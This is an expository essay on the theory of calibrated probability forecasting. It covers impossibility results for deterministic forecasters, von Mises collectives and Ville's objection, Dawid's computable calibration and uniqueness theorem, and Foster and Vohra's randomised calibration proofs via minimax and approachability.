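Mark Schervish, a statistician who also commented on Oakes's article in 1985, showed that each method has uncountably many bad sequences, which means that no numbered list could contain them all. One way to see this is to let Nature apply its rule on every day except days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when the weather may be anything. These free days are too few to make the forecasts calibrated. There are uncountably many ways to choose the weather on them, and each produces a different bad sequence.

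Schervish also proved that uncountably many sequences defeat every computable method at once. A computer program is a finite text, so we can number the computable methods 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose Nature works against method 1, then against 1 and 2 in turn, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on, so that every method comes up infinitely often. Each time, it applies its rule to one method for nine times as many days as have already passed. By the end of that stretch, the new days outweigh the old ones, and on the high days or the low days the method's average forecast differs from the observed frequency by at least 0.3. Since this keeps happening to every method, none of them is calibrated. No program could print this sequence, because such a program would give a computable method that forecasts it perfectly.

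Belot quotes Schervish's conclusion that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability." This conclusion is stronger than the counting argument supports, because an uncountable set can still be small in other ways.

### Two ways for a set of sequences to be rare

Dawid replied to Schervish in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*. According to Belot, he argued that the sequences that defeat all computable methods must still be sparse, because every computable coherent forecaster gives them probability zero. This follows from the 1982 theorem, which shows that a coherent forecaster is certain he will be calibrated. If his method is computable, he would be miscalibrated on these sequences, so he must give them probability zero.

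If a fair coin decides the weather, any particular weather sequence has probability zero, because the chance of matching its first n days is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. In general, a set of sequences has probability zero if we can list finite beginnings whose probabilities add up to less than any positive number we choose, with every sequence in the set starting with one of them.

The second sense of rarity comes from topology and doesn't involve probabilities. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if any finite weather record can be followed by a run of days that puts the sequence outside the set, whatever happens afterwards. For example, the sequences that never have two rainy days in a row form a nowhere dense set, because two rainy days can follow any record. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences without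 it form a meagre set.

A set of sequences can be large in one sense and small in the other. If a fair coin decides whether each day is rainy, the proportion of rainy days tends to 50% with probability one, yet the set of sequences with this property is meagre. Each such sequence keeps the proportion between 40% and 60% from some day onwards. For any one starting day, the sequences that do so form a nowhere dense set, because any finite record can be followed by a wet spell long enough to push the proportion above 60%.

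Belot's theorem shows that the sequences on which a given method is high-low calibrated are rare in this second sense, meaning that they form a meagre set. In his two-player game, the winner uses Nature's rule on each of her turns until the average error on the high days or the low days is at least 0.25. The other player cannot undo this permanently, because the winner always gets another turn. There are only countably many computable methods, and a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so no computable method is high-low calibrated on a typical sequence.

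Dawid's answer differs from Belot's because it depends on how probable those turns are, while Belot's topological answer depends only on whether they can happen. If 100 days have passed, a turn nine times as long needs 900 days that all go against the method. A forecaster who says about 50% each day gives that particular run a probability of about one in 10²⁷¹, and the next turn needs 9,000 such days. The probabilities fall so fast that he is certain such runs will eventually stop occurring.

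Dawid's measure also covers only forecasters whose probabilities a program can calculate. A person can coherently give probability one to a particular bad sequence. V'yugin (2008), in *On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences*, constructed a less contrived case, a program that tosses coins to produce its output. With probability arbitrarily close to one, it prints an infinite sequence on which each computable method fails on some set of days selected by a computable rule. Even methods that randomise fail, as long as they ignore their own earlier draws. This doesn't contradict Dawid, because the program sometimes stops printing for ever, and no other program can calculate the odds of its next digit.

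### May a Bayesian still be sure?

To support his charge against Bayesian certainty, Belot compares calibration with a problem that David Freedman studied in the 1960s, in which a Bayesian tries to learn the probabilities behind a chance mechanism with infinitely many possible outcomes. In Freedman's problem, most starting distributions (in the topological sense) fail to find most of the possible truths, although their holders are certain of success. But some distributions succeed whatever the truth is, so a careful Bayesian can choose one of those, whereas no distribution guarantees calibration whatever happens.

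Belot extended the charge to Bayesian learning more widely in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013); "orgulity" is an old word for pride. *Pride and Probability* explains that the argument gets its force from the fact that topological rarity is the same for everyone, whereas probability zero expresses one person's opinion. But because topological rarity doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, it also leaves out everything they know about the weather. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018) object that the topological standard defeats itself, because it demands extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. For example, in a typical sequence the proportion of rainy days swings for ever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. A person whose probabilities followed topology would have to be certain of that, and such certainty is not modest. Belot can answer that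 he needs only the weaker claim that reason should not force anyone to rule out a typical event.

A Bayesian can meet even that demand by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. De Finetti's coherence doesn't require this rule, but Dawid's proof did, although he believed that his general conclusion would survive without it. Without the rule, a forecaster can say 50% every day, whatever the weather has been, and also be certain that the rain will one day stop for good. She gives probability zero to its having stopped by any particular date, which the rule would forbid because the zeros don't add up to one. So she is coherent and also certain that her forecasts will turn out miscalibrated.

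Gong and colleagues (2021) criticise modest probabilities of the kind that the philosopher Adam Elga proposed in 2016, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. The example also shows that such modesty changes little. Over any finite number of days, the forecaster has exactly the same probabilities as someone who believes the coin is fair and is certain of being calibrated. Both give the same tiny probability to a gap of 0.25 between forecast and frequency over the next 500 days, and both have the same reason to doubt their probabilities if it appears. A Bayesian may therefore be almost sure of his calibration over any long stretch fixed in advance, as far as he trusts his own distribution. Certainty about the infinite future depends on an extra axiom, and it gives other people no reason to trust his forecasts, since a bad forecaster who accepts the axiom is just as certain.

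## Which sets of days should count?

No forecaster can guarantee high-low calibration when Nature reacts to the forecasts. When the weather does not depend on the forecasts, a check on two sets of days can be very easy to pass. In Foster and Vohra's example, two dry days followed by two rainy days repeat forever, and a forecaster passes by saying 50% every day.

| Days checked | Weather on those days | Average forecast | Frequency of rain |
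|---|---|---|---|
| All | dry, dry, rain, rain, … | 50% | 50% |
| Odd days | dry, rain, dry, rain, … | 50% | 50% |
| Even days | dry, rain, dry, rain, … | 50% | 50% |
| Days 4, 8, 12, … | rain, rain, rain, … | 50% | 100% |

The forecaster passes on all days, on the odd days and on the even days, even though it rains on every fourth day and on every day that follows two dry ones.

Adding the failed set to the list is not enough, because for any finite list there is a predictable weather pattern on which a constant forecast of 50% passes. To construct one, we group the days by which of the listed sets they belong to, and within each group we alternate dry and rainy days, starting with a dry one. Every listed set is made up of these groups, so half its days are rainy and the forecast passes. If the list contains the odd days and the even days, this rule produces dry, dry, rain, rain. If the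 checker also lists every fourth day starting from day 1, from day 2, from day 3 and from day 4, it produces four dry days followed by four rainy ones. Anyone who knows the rule can predict the weather perfectly, but a forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% is still calibrated on every listed set.

### Systems for beating the casino

The statistician Abraham Wald devised the recipe in the 1930s, before Dawid asked his question, to defend a theory of probability proposed by the applied mathematician Richard von Mises.

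In 1919 von Mises proposed basing probability on idealised infinite sequences of trials, which he called collectives. For coin tosses, as Bienvenu and Shen (2009) explain in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, he required that the proportion of heads approach a limit, and that the limit be the same in any infinite subsequence that a place-selection rule picks out. Such a rule decides whether to include each toss by looking only at earlier ones. It may pick the prime-numbered tosses, or those that come straight after a head, but not the tosses that land heads. As evidence, von Mises cited casinos, where thousands of people had invented systems for choosing when to bet and all had failed in the long run.

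Von Mises's place-selection rules are outcome-based checking rules. A collective with limit 50% is therefore a sequence on which the constant forecast of 50% passes every check.

Von Mises didn't settle which rules he meant. If every conceivable rule counts, the only collectives are those with limit 0 or 1. For any set of numbers, some rule picks exactly the tosses with those numbers, whatever their results. One of these rules happens to pick all the tosses that come up heads and no others, so the frequency of heads among them is 100%. This rule doesn't break von Mises's condition, because it selects each toss without using that toss's result.

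Wald fixed a countable family of rules, meaning one that can be written as a numbered list, possibly infinite. He proved that for any such family, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many collectives with limit p. There is now a short proof. When a coin that lands heads with probability p is tossed repeatedly, the tosses that any one rule selects behave like independent tosses of the same coin, so if there are infinitely many of them, their frequency of heads tends to p with probability one. Each rule therefore has probability zero of failing, and because the list is countable, the probability that any rule on it fails is also zero.

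Wald also wanted to construct a collective explicitly, so he used the recipe above, adding the rules one at a time, each when the record was long enough for the disturbance not to matter. Von Mises concluded that his theory was consistent. He argued that we may not know in advance which rules we will want to use, but we can reasonably assume that they form a finite or countable set.

In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed using the computable rules. This choice fits the casino argument, because a gambler cannot use a system without a procedure for applying it. It also meets Wald's condition, since there are only countably many programs.

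### Ville's objection

The French mathematician Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that no countable family of selection rules could capture everything we expect of a random sequence. For any such family, there is a sequence that passes every check with a rain frequency of 50%, even though at no point have there been more rainy days than dry ones. With a fair coin, the probability that heads never take the lead is about 0.8% over 10,000 tosses, and it shrinks to zero as the tosses continue.

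For a finite list of rules, Wald's recipe produces such a sequence, because each rainy day can be paired with an earlier dry day of the same class. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, show that with k rules, the number of rainy days on any listed set never falls more than 2ᵏ short of half, however long the record. An infinite list is harder, because if new rules come in too quickly, each day may belong to a class that has never occurred before, and then every day is dry. The proof avoids this by letting a new rule affect the weather only after the earlier rules have had enough days to even out.

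Suppose the numbers of dry and rainy days in such a sequence were equal infinitely often. The day after each tie would have to be dry, because otherwise rain would take the lead. A checker who selected the days after ties would then catch the forecaster who says 50%. So if the family includes this rule, the ties must eventually stop. By the same reasoning, the lead of the dry days can't keep returning to any given number. It must grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of days.

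A gambler who bets £1 at even odds on a dry day, every day, would never be in debt on this sequence and would eventually win any sum. Calibration does not detect this because it measures only the average per day, and the winnings per day shrink to zero. Ville therefore proposed judging sequences by whether a gambler could grow rich on them, which is a stricter test. The probabilist William Feller wrote in a review that Ville had changed the definition for unfathomable reasons.

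Ville's objection is serious for von Mises, who needed conditions strong enough to define a random sequence. It matters less for a requirement on forecasters, because failing a frequency check counts against a forecaster whether or not stricter tests exist.

### Every computable set

Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* applied the idea to forecasts that may change every day. Dawid called a forecaster computably calibrated on a weather sequence if the forecaster is calibrated on every infinite set of days that a computable checking rule selects. In Belot's account of the definition, the rule may use past weather and the forecast just made for that day. If the forecast is 50% every day, the requirement reduces to von Mises's condition with Church's choice of rules. Unlike von Mises, Dawid didn't need repeated trials of the same event. By his 1982 theorem, a coherent forecaster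 is certain that he will pass all these checks, since there are only countably many of them.

A computable check is a program that reaches a decision for every possible weather record, so a program that runs forever on some records doesn't count. A computable forecaster is a program that calculates tomorrow's probability from the record to any requested accuracy. The checking program can run the forecaster, so a check that uses its forecasts needs only the past weather as input. But the checking program can't always determine whether a forecast is exactly 30% or very slightly less, because any finite number of decimal places may leave the question open. Checks on computable forecasters therefore need a small tolerance around such cutoffs.

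### Two forecasters who both pass

Checking all these sets catches bad forecasters, and it also limits how much those who pass can disagree in the long run. Dawid proved that if two computable forecasters are both computably calibrated on the same weather, the difference between their forecasts tends to zero.

Suppose the difference between their forecasts for day t, p(t) and q(t), doesn't tend to zero. Then they differ by at least some fixed margin, say 0.1, on infinitely many days. One of them must be higher by that margin infinitely often, and we can suppose it is p.

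A program can select the days on which p is clearly higher. Each evening it runs both forecasters, calculates p(t) − q(t) for the next day to within 0.02, and selects that day if the result is at least 0.08. It selects every day on which the true gap is 0.1 or more, so it selects infinitely many days. It never selects a day on which the gap is below 0.06, so the average of p over the selected days is always at least 0.06 above the average of q.

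Both forecasters are calibrated on this set, because a program selected it. The averages of p and q must therefore both approach the frequency of rain on these days, so they can't stay 0.06 apart. The same argument works for any other margin, with a correspondingly finer calculation, so the difference between p and q must tend to zero.

In the persistent weather described earlier, one forecaster says 50% every day and another says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. The program selects the days on which the second forecast is clearly higher, which are the days after rain. It rains on 80% of them, so the first forecaster's 50% is too low on those days. The checker finds this by comparing the two forecasts, without having to suspect beforehand that rain tends to follow rain.

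The argument also has some force over a finite period. Suppose one forecast is at least 0.3 higher than the other on 500 selected days. Whatever the weather, at least one of the two average forecasts for those days will differ from the frequency of rain by 0.15 or more. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, a coherent forecaster would have assigned a probability of less than one in two billion to a gap that large over 500 days.

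Both forecasters have to be computable, and *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction* also states Dawid's theorem with this condition. To see why, suppose a fair coin decides the weather. One forecaster says 50% every day, and the other has a crystal ball and says 0% or 100%, always correctly. With probability one, both pass every computable check, although they differ by 50 percentage points every day. The first forecaster would fail a check on the days when the crystal ball shows rain, but no program can work out those days from the past weather.

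### Objective, but relative to what one knows

Dawid proposed that the values on which successful forecasters agree can count as the correct, objective probabilities for that particular sequence. This is unexpected from an admirer of de Finetti, whose motto was "Probability does not exist", but the shared values are objective only in the sense that everyone who passes the checks has to arrive at them. Dawid didn't mean that each day has a hidden chance of rain that forecasters try to estimate. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), he says of such objective risks for individual cases that "there are no such things!"

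They also depend on what the forecaster and the checker are allowed to know, which Dawid calls the information base. In the persistent weather example, different information bases give different values.

| Information available | Forecasts that pass |
|---|---|
| The date only | 50% every day |
| The date and past weather | 80% after rain, 20% after a dry day |
| Everything that determines the weather, if anything does | 100% or 0% |

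These answers don't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because it only compares forecasters who have the same information and face the same checks. The person who knows only the date doesn't have to pass a check on the days after rain. On the days when the less informed forecaster says 50%, the better informed forecaster's probabilities vary but average 50%. Similarly, on the days when the second forecaster says 80%, someone who could foresee everything would say 100% four times out of five.

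Dawid concludes that a person can believe the weather is fully determined in advance and still regard 80% as the right probability of rain for anyone who doesn't have the information that determines the outcome.

His 2014 article applies the same reasoning to prisoners. Suppose an assessor must give the probability that each prisoner will reoffend, and knows only which of nine risk categories a standard questionnaire puts him in. The assessor passes if and only if she gives everyone in a category the same probability and that probability matches the category's actual rate of reoffending. More detailed information would allow sharper forecasts, but they would be harder to get right. Dawid therefore thinks a court might reasonably restrict the information to a few characteristics, which the law could specify.

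Dawid's theory has serious gaps, most of which he points out himself. A forecaster who passes could change his forecasts for the first thousand days to anything and still pass, so the theory never gives a definite probability for any one day. It implies that forecasters who pass will agree in the long run, but it doesn't explain how to pass, and no program can find the right values for every sequence. No computable forecaster passes on Schervish's sequences, so they have no such values for forecasters to agree on. Dawid therefore proved only that there is at most one set of long-run values for a given information base. I think it is fair to call these values "objective" when somebody passes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anybody will.

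Events without a natural order cause a further difficulty. In 2004 Dawid wrote that one could apply the checks to any collection of events by first putting them in some order, and that the exact order did not matter in the long run. By 2014 he was less confident, and thought that if many students sit many examinations, several times each, different ways of putting the results in a single sequence might well lead to inconsistent requirements.

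### Jeffreys's law

Dawid regards his uniqueness theorem as one case of a wider principle, which he calls Jeffreys's law after the Cambridge geophysicist and Bayesian Harold Jeffreys. It holds that if observation can never tell two theories apart, we don't need to tell them apart, because they will end up making the same predictions. *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction* (2009) suggests that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins may have proved the first case, in 1962. They showed that if two distributions give probability zero to exactly the same events, then under either one it is certain that the two will come to agree about the entire future, not just tomorrow.

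Dawid's theorem requires both forecasters to pass the test on the weather that actually occurs, but it doesn't require their distributions to be similar in this way. Its conclusion covers only the forecast for the next day. Von Mises's frequencies are enough to prove it, and when Vovk and Shafer interviewed Dawid, Vovk remarked that Dawid hadn't needed Ville's stricter test. Vovk's *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) gives a betting version, in which at least one of two forecasters is discredited unless their forecasts become almost identical.

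Calibration can miss differences between forecasters that a stricter test would find. Compare a forecaster who says 50% every day with one whose forecast on day t is 50% plus 1/√t, which makes 51% on day 10,000 and 50.1% on day one million. On any infinite set of days, the average difference between their forecasts tends to zero, so either both are calibrated on that set or neither is. Yet if each forecaster treats the days as independent, some event has probability one for one of them and zero for the other. Dawid's 2004 paper gives the general condition. No test that relies on events of probability one can separate two forecasters if the squares of the differences between their forecasts have a finite sum. Here the squares are 1/t, whose sum is infinite. If the differences were 1/t instead, the sum would be finite and no such test could separate the forecasters.

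### Why not every set?

If a longer list of sets makes a better check, why stop at the computable ones? Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he hadn't been particularly concerned with computability itself. He wanted the broadest principle he could find that would still leave him with "a countable number of things to think about", because an uncountable number "doesn't work".

A coherent forecaster is certain that he will pass each check, so he is also certain that he will pass every check on a countable list, but this doesn't extend to an uncountable collection. Suppose that a fair coin decides the weather and the forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance of rain every day. He is certain to pass the check on any set of dates fixed in advance. But there are uncountably many sets of dates, and one of them consists of exactly the days on which it will rain. On that set his average forecast is 50% and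 the frequency of rain is 100%, so he is certain to fail at least one check.

A forecaster can pass on every set of days only if his forecasts approach 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones. Suppose it rains on infinitely many days for which he forecast less than 90%. On the set of exactly those days, it always rains but his average forecast is below 90%, so he fails. To pass, he must give at least 90% to every rainy day from some point on. The same argument works for every other threshold below 100%, and a corresponding one applies to dry days. Requiring calibration on every set would therefore disqualify even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities exactly, whenever the weather was really a matter of chance.

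Requiring calibration on only countably many sets of days avoids this defect, and a forecaster who randomises can meet that requirement whatever the weather does. Computable rules are one way to choose the sets. Vovk suggested the rules that a formula of set theory can express, and Dawid agreed that there could be different ways of choosing. The uniqueness theorem only requires the family to contain the sets of days on which one of the forecasters being compared gives a clearly higher probability than the other.

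Even when only computable sets of days count, a computable forecaster can't pass every check if he keeps missing a pattern that a program could have found. If a program can generate the weather, a forecaster who runs it is always right and so passes every check. By the uniqueness theorem, the forecasts of any other computable forecaster who passes must come to agree with his. If the weather repeats dry, dry, rain, rain, those forecasts must approach 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%.

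## How can a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather be calibrated?

A forecaster can avoid Oakes's result by randomising each forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra proved that some randomised forecasting method is calibrated with probability one on every weather sequence. The probability comes entirely from the forecaster's random choices, so the theorem assumes nothing about the weather. The method uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes and needs no knowledge of meteorology.

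Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra wrote up the result as a technical report in 1991, but took seven years to get it into a journal. According to Hart, many editors rejected the paper without sending it to referees, saying the result "cannot be true". Their disbelief is understandable, since Oakes and Dawid had shown in 1985 that every fixed method fails on some sequence.

### What the lottery changes

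Dawid's rule, that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, works only if the weather can depend on the forecast. Suppose instead that the weather is fixed first and the forecaster then draws 45% or 55% with equal chances, so the weather can't depend on which side of 50% the forecast falls.

Drawing the forecast at random from 45% and 55% makes it much harder for Nature to spoil the forecaster's record. If Nature sends rain every day, the record soon shows too many rainy days at both 45% and 55%, and he can draw from higher numbers instead. If Nature mixes rainy and dry days equally, it rains on about half of the days with each forecast, because the weather cannot depend on the draw, so each forecast is off by only about 5 percentage points.

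If an adversary sees the randomly drawn forecast before fixing the outcome, it can use Dawid's rule again. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) treats this case as equivalent to forbidding random forecasts. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, compare it to a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose at random, which stops working once the opponent learns the choice. Hiding the draw is no problem for rain, which doesn't depend on the forecast, but it can be impossible when drivers hear a forecast of traffic jams before they choose a route.

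The forecaster also can't replace the random draw with its average. Someone who says 50% instead of drawing 45% or 55% is using a fixed method again. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) explains that the average forecast leads to a different record, because misses on a 45% day and a 55% day go into different groups, while two misses at 50% go into the same group.

### If Nature announced its strategy first

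The shortest proof of the theorem comes from the game theorist Sergiu Hart, who offered it in 1995 at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem. He treats forecasting as a game that lasts a fixed number of days, T, in which the forecaster may use only m evenly spaced values. The forecaster tries to minimize the calibration error against an opponent, called Nature, that tries to maximize it. A strategy for Nature is a rule that sets the next day's chance of rain after every possible record of weather and forecasts.

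Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy before the game starts. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of rain every evening and round it to the nearest permitted forecast. For example, Nature might announce that the chance of rain will be 83% after any day with a forecast below 50%, and 32% after any other day. If the permitted forecasts are 5%, 15%, …, 95%, the forecaster says 85% when yesterday's forecast was below 50%, and 35% otherwise.

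His errors now have only two sources, rounding and luck. Write q for the true chance of rain on a given day, c for the rounded forecast and a for the outcome. Then

a − c = (q − c) + (a − q),

where q − c is the rounding error and a − q is luck.

Rounding moves the forecast by at most 1/(2m), so over T days it adds at most T/(2m) to the total calibration error.

To bound the effect of luck, suppose the forecaster announced a particular value on n days. By the same calculation as in the proof of Dawid's theorem, the sum of a − q over those days has an expected square of at most n/4, so its expected size is at most √n/2. The total of these bounds over all m values is largest when he announces each value on T/m days, which gives m × ½√(T/m) = ½√(mT).

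The forecaster's expected total error is therefore at most

T/(2m) + ½√(mT).

A finer grid lowers the first term and raises the second. The bounds look like this for a million days.

| Values on the grid (m) | Rounding, at most | Luck, at most | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 |

The two terms are equal when m is the cube root of T. Both are then half of T^(2/3), so the total error is at most T^(2/3). For a million days, this means 100 values and a total error of at most 10,000, or 0.01 a day. Using about 160 values would lower the bound slightly, to 9,450, but no choice of m improves on the power 2/3. If the game lasts a thousand times longer, the bound on the total error grows a hundredfold and the bound on the error per day falls to a tenth.

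Hart tightened the bound a little by noting that luck matters less when rain is nearly certain or nearly impossible, which cuts the number of days needed by about a third. For more than two decades, nobody found a method with a power smaller than 2/3. We now know that a forecaster can do slightly better than honest rounding, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) reduces the power to about 0.663.

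### From an announced strategy to a secret one

In the real game Nature announces nothing, so the forecaster can't calculate the chance of rain. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that he can do just as well without the announcement. It applies to any game in which two players each have finitely many plans and may choose among them at random. Suppose that for every strategy Nature could announce, the forecaster has a reply that keeps his expected error to at most v. Then the theorem guarantees him a single strategy that keeps his expected error to at most v against every strategy Nature could use.

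The smallest version of the game lasts one day and allows two forecasts, 0.25 and 0.75. The errors are as follows.

| Forecast | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If Nature announces a 60% chance of rain, the forecaster says 0.75 and expects an error of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.45. The worst announcement for him is a 50% chance, which gives an expected error of 0.5 whichever number he chooses, so with an announcement his expected error never has to exceed 0.5. By the theorem, he can guarantee the same 0.5 without an announcement. He does this by drawing 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chances, which gives an expected error of 0.5 whether or not it rains. If he had to settle on one number openly, Nature could choose the weather that makes his error 0.75.

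Hart points out that the theorem looks like a logical mistake, because it goes from "for every strategy of Nature there is a good reply" to "one reply is good against every strategy of Nature." The same reasoning would conclude that one woman is the mother of all children because every child has a mother. The step is valid here because the players may choose by lot and each has only finitely many plans. Without lotteries, it fails even in the one-day game. With infinitely many plans, it can fail too, as in the game where two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins. Anyone who knows the opponent's number can beat it, but no choice is good against every opponent. Hart therefore fixed the number of days and restricted the forecasts to a grid.

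For the game of T days, the theorem gives the forecaster a strategy with an expected total error of at most T/(2m) + ½√(mT), whatever Nature does. Over a million days with 100 values, this bound is 10,000, the same as before, although he now knows nothing about the chance of rain. The bound holds even against an opponent who has studied his method in detail, because the theorem also covers that opponent's strategy.

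Formally, the strategy is a lottery over complete plans, each of which fixes a forecast for every possible record. This amounts to picking one member at random from a large crowd of fixed forecasters, and Nature must try to defeat them all with the same weather. Foster and Vohra quote Schervish's remark that the more forecasts Nature tries to discredit at once, the more freedom forecasters have to look good. The forecaster doesn't need to choose a whole plan in advance. By a theorem that the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1953, a player who remembers the whole game can get the same results with a fresh random draw each evening.

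A bound on the expected error also limits how often unlucky draws can produce a much larger error. If the expected error is 0.01 a day, the probability of an error above 0.1 a day is at most one in ten. Mannor and Stoltz prove a much stronger bound for a related method. In their bound, the part of the error due to luck grows only as the square root of log(1/δ), where δ is the probability that the error exceeds the bound. Lowering δ from one in ten to one in a million makes that part only about two and a half times as large.

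### Steering the errors towards zero

Hart's proof shows that a good strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. There are too many possible plans to search directly. Foster and Vohra count them for a simplified game in which Nature fixes the weather in advance. Suppose the forecaster can choose from eleven forecasts, 0%, 10%, …, 100%. In a three-day game, a plan must give a forecast for each of seven possible records of past weather: the empty one, two records of one day and four of two days. That makes 11⁷, or about 19 million, plans. For ten days, the number of plans has more than a thousand digits. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, accordingly describes the minimax step as mainly an argument for existence.

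Foster and Vohra's 1991 report gave an explicit method, but Foster describes the proof that it worked as very long. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999), he shortened it using a theorem that David Blackwell had published in 1956 about repeated games with several scores. Each round of such a game produces a list of scores, and the player tries to bring the average list into a target set. The set is approachable if the player can do this whatever the opponent does.

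Calibration becomes such a game if we record each day's result as a list with one entry for each permitted forecast. If the forecaster says 0.35 and it rains, the entry for 0.35 is 0.65 and the others are zero. If it stays dry, the entry for 0.35 is −0.35 and the others are again zero. After T days, each entry of the average list is the number of rainy days with that forecast minus the number predicted, all divided by T. The sum of the entries' absolute values is therefore the calibration error per day. The forecaster's target is the set of lists for which this sum is at most 1/(2m), the largest possible rounding error.

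The target set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Blackwell proved that a player can approach a closed convex set if and only if, for every lottery the opponent might use in a single round, the player has a reply whose expected list lies in the set. Here the opponent's lottery is a chance of rain q. The forecaster replies with the permitted value nearest q, so the expected list has one entry of size at most 1/(2m) and zeros elsewhere, which puts it in the target set. This is essentially the whole of Mannor and Stoltz's proof, which they describe as ten lines long. Like Hart's proof, it starts with the case where the opponent's chances are known, but only for one day at a time.

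Blackwell's theorem also gives the forecaster a rule to follow each evening. He finds the point of the target set closest to his current average list, and the direction from that point to the average. He then chooses the odds of his lottery so that, whatever the weather, the expected next list lies no further in that direction than the closest point. Blackwell proved that such odds always exist.

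The effect is like a walk in which each step, on average, is at right angles to the line back home or turns towards home. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles adds only its own squared length to the squared distance from home, so after 10,000 steps of one metre the walker is about 100 metres away. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, shows by the same calculation that the average list in Blackwell's game comes within a distance of order 1/√T of the target. Adding up the errors in m entries can give a total √m times as large as this straight-line distance, so the total calibration error from this source over T days is of order √(mT). Rounding adds an error of order T/m, so the best grid again has about T^(1/3) values and the total error is again of order T^(2/3).

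This method is practical. In Mannor and Stoltz's general version, the forecaster solves an optimisation problem each evening. Foster's rule for rain needs only about as many operations as there are values on the grid. It always draws at random between two neighbouring values, so only the last digit of the forecast is unpredictable.

Foster listed several earlier proofs when he published his own, and Mannor and Stoltz added another ten years later. One proof on Foster's list, by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, uses a small minimax argument each day instead of one for the whole game. Others are based on regret. For every pair of permitted values, the forecaster checks whether he would have had a better Brier score if he had said, for instance, 40% on all the days when he said 30%. If it rained on 38% of those days, he would have, and the method makes him less likely to say 30% while this regret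 lasts. Once no such change would help, the frequency of rain at each forecast must be at least as close to that forecast as to any other permitted value, so he is calibrated up to rounding.

Foster and Hart describe the principle common to all these methods as choosing today's forecast so that its error will tend to offset past errors, and they suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than forecasting.

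### Why the grid must keep getting finer

With a fixed grid, the bound on the daily error never falls below the error from rounding. A better way of randomising can't remove this limit, because V'yugin found a version of Oakes's example that works against forecasters who randomise. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, used the minimax argument to show that a randomising forecaster can almost surely stop a gambler from growing infinitely rich by betting against the forecasts. The gambler must announce each day how he would bet at every possible forecast. Since many tests besides calibration can be turned into betting strategies, this also answers Ville's complaint that frequencies alone are too weak a test. V'yugin's example was aimed at this theorem, and he proved that the forecaster can stop the gambler only by stating forecasts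 to ever greater precision.

Suppose the numbers the forecaster may draw are always at least Δ apart. Before each day, Nature looks at his lottery. If more than half of the probability lies on numbers above 50%, Nature keeps the day dry, and otherwise it makes it rain. Nature uses only the lottery's probabilities, so it obeys the rule about hidden draws.

Let H be the running total of outcome minus forecast over the days when the forecaster draws a number above 50%, and L the total over the other days. Suppose he will draw 45% or 55% with equal chances, so that Δ is 0.1 and Nature sends rain. A draw of 45% raises L by 0.55 and a draw of 55% raises H by 0.45, so on average L gains 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.05 on H. If he instead draws 55% with probability 0.6, Nature keeps the day dry. On average L then falls by 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 and H by 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, so L gains 0.15 on H.

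In general, L gains at least Δ/2 a day on H, on average. On a dry day, for example, more than half of the probability is on the higher numbers, and each of these is at least Δ above every lower one. After a large number T of days, the gap between L and H is at least about TΔ/2, so one of the two totals must be at least about TΔ/4 in size. An average error of about Δ/4 a day therefore persists, either on the days with forecasts above 50% or on the others.

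The same calculation gives a minimum error to compare with Hart's bound. The total calibration error is at least the sum of the sizes of L and H, so Nature can force its expected value to be at least TΔ/2. On a grid of m evenly spaced values, the distance Δ between neighbouring values is 1/m, so the minimum is T/(2m), which is the amount Hart allowed for rounding. With ten values, Nature can keep the expected error at 0.05 a day or more, however long the forecasting continues. Foster and Hart describe a simple method whose error per day falls to Δ/2 in the long run.

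To bring the error to zero, the forecaster has to refine the grid as he goes along. Mannor and Stoltz let him start afresh in stages, each twice as long as the one before, and choose a grid to suit each stage's length. A stage of 32,768 days has about 32 values, and one eight times as long has about 64. Each stage adds an error of the order of its length to the power 2/3. The bounds on these errors grow so quickly that their sum is less than three times the latest one. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error per day over T days therefore falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), and on every sequence it tends to zero with probability one.

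## How can one forecaster be calibrated on countably many sets of days at once?

The calibration methods described so far match forecasts to frequencies on days that share a forecast. A thorough checker would also require a match on Sundays, on days after rain and on many other sets of days. For any countable list of sets, some forecaster can meet this requirement whatever the weather does. Whether the forecaster has to randomise depends on whether the checker may see a day's forecast before deciding whether to select that day.

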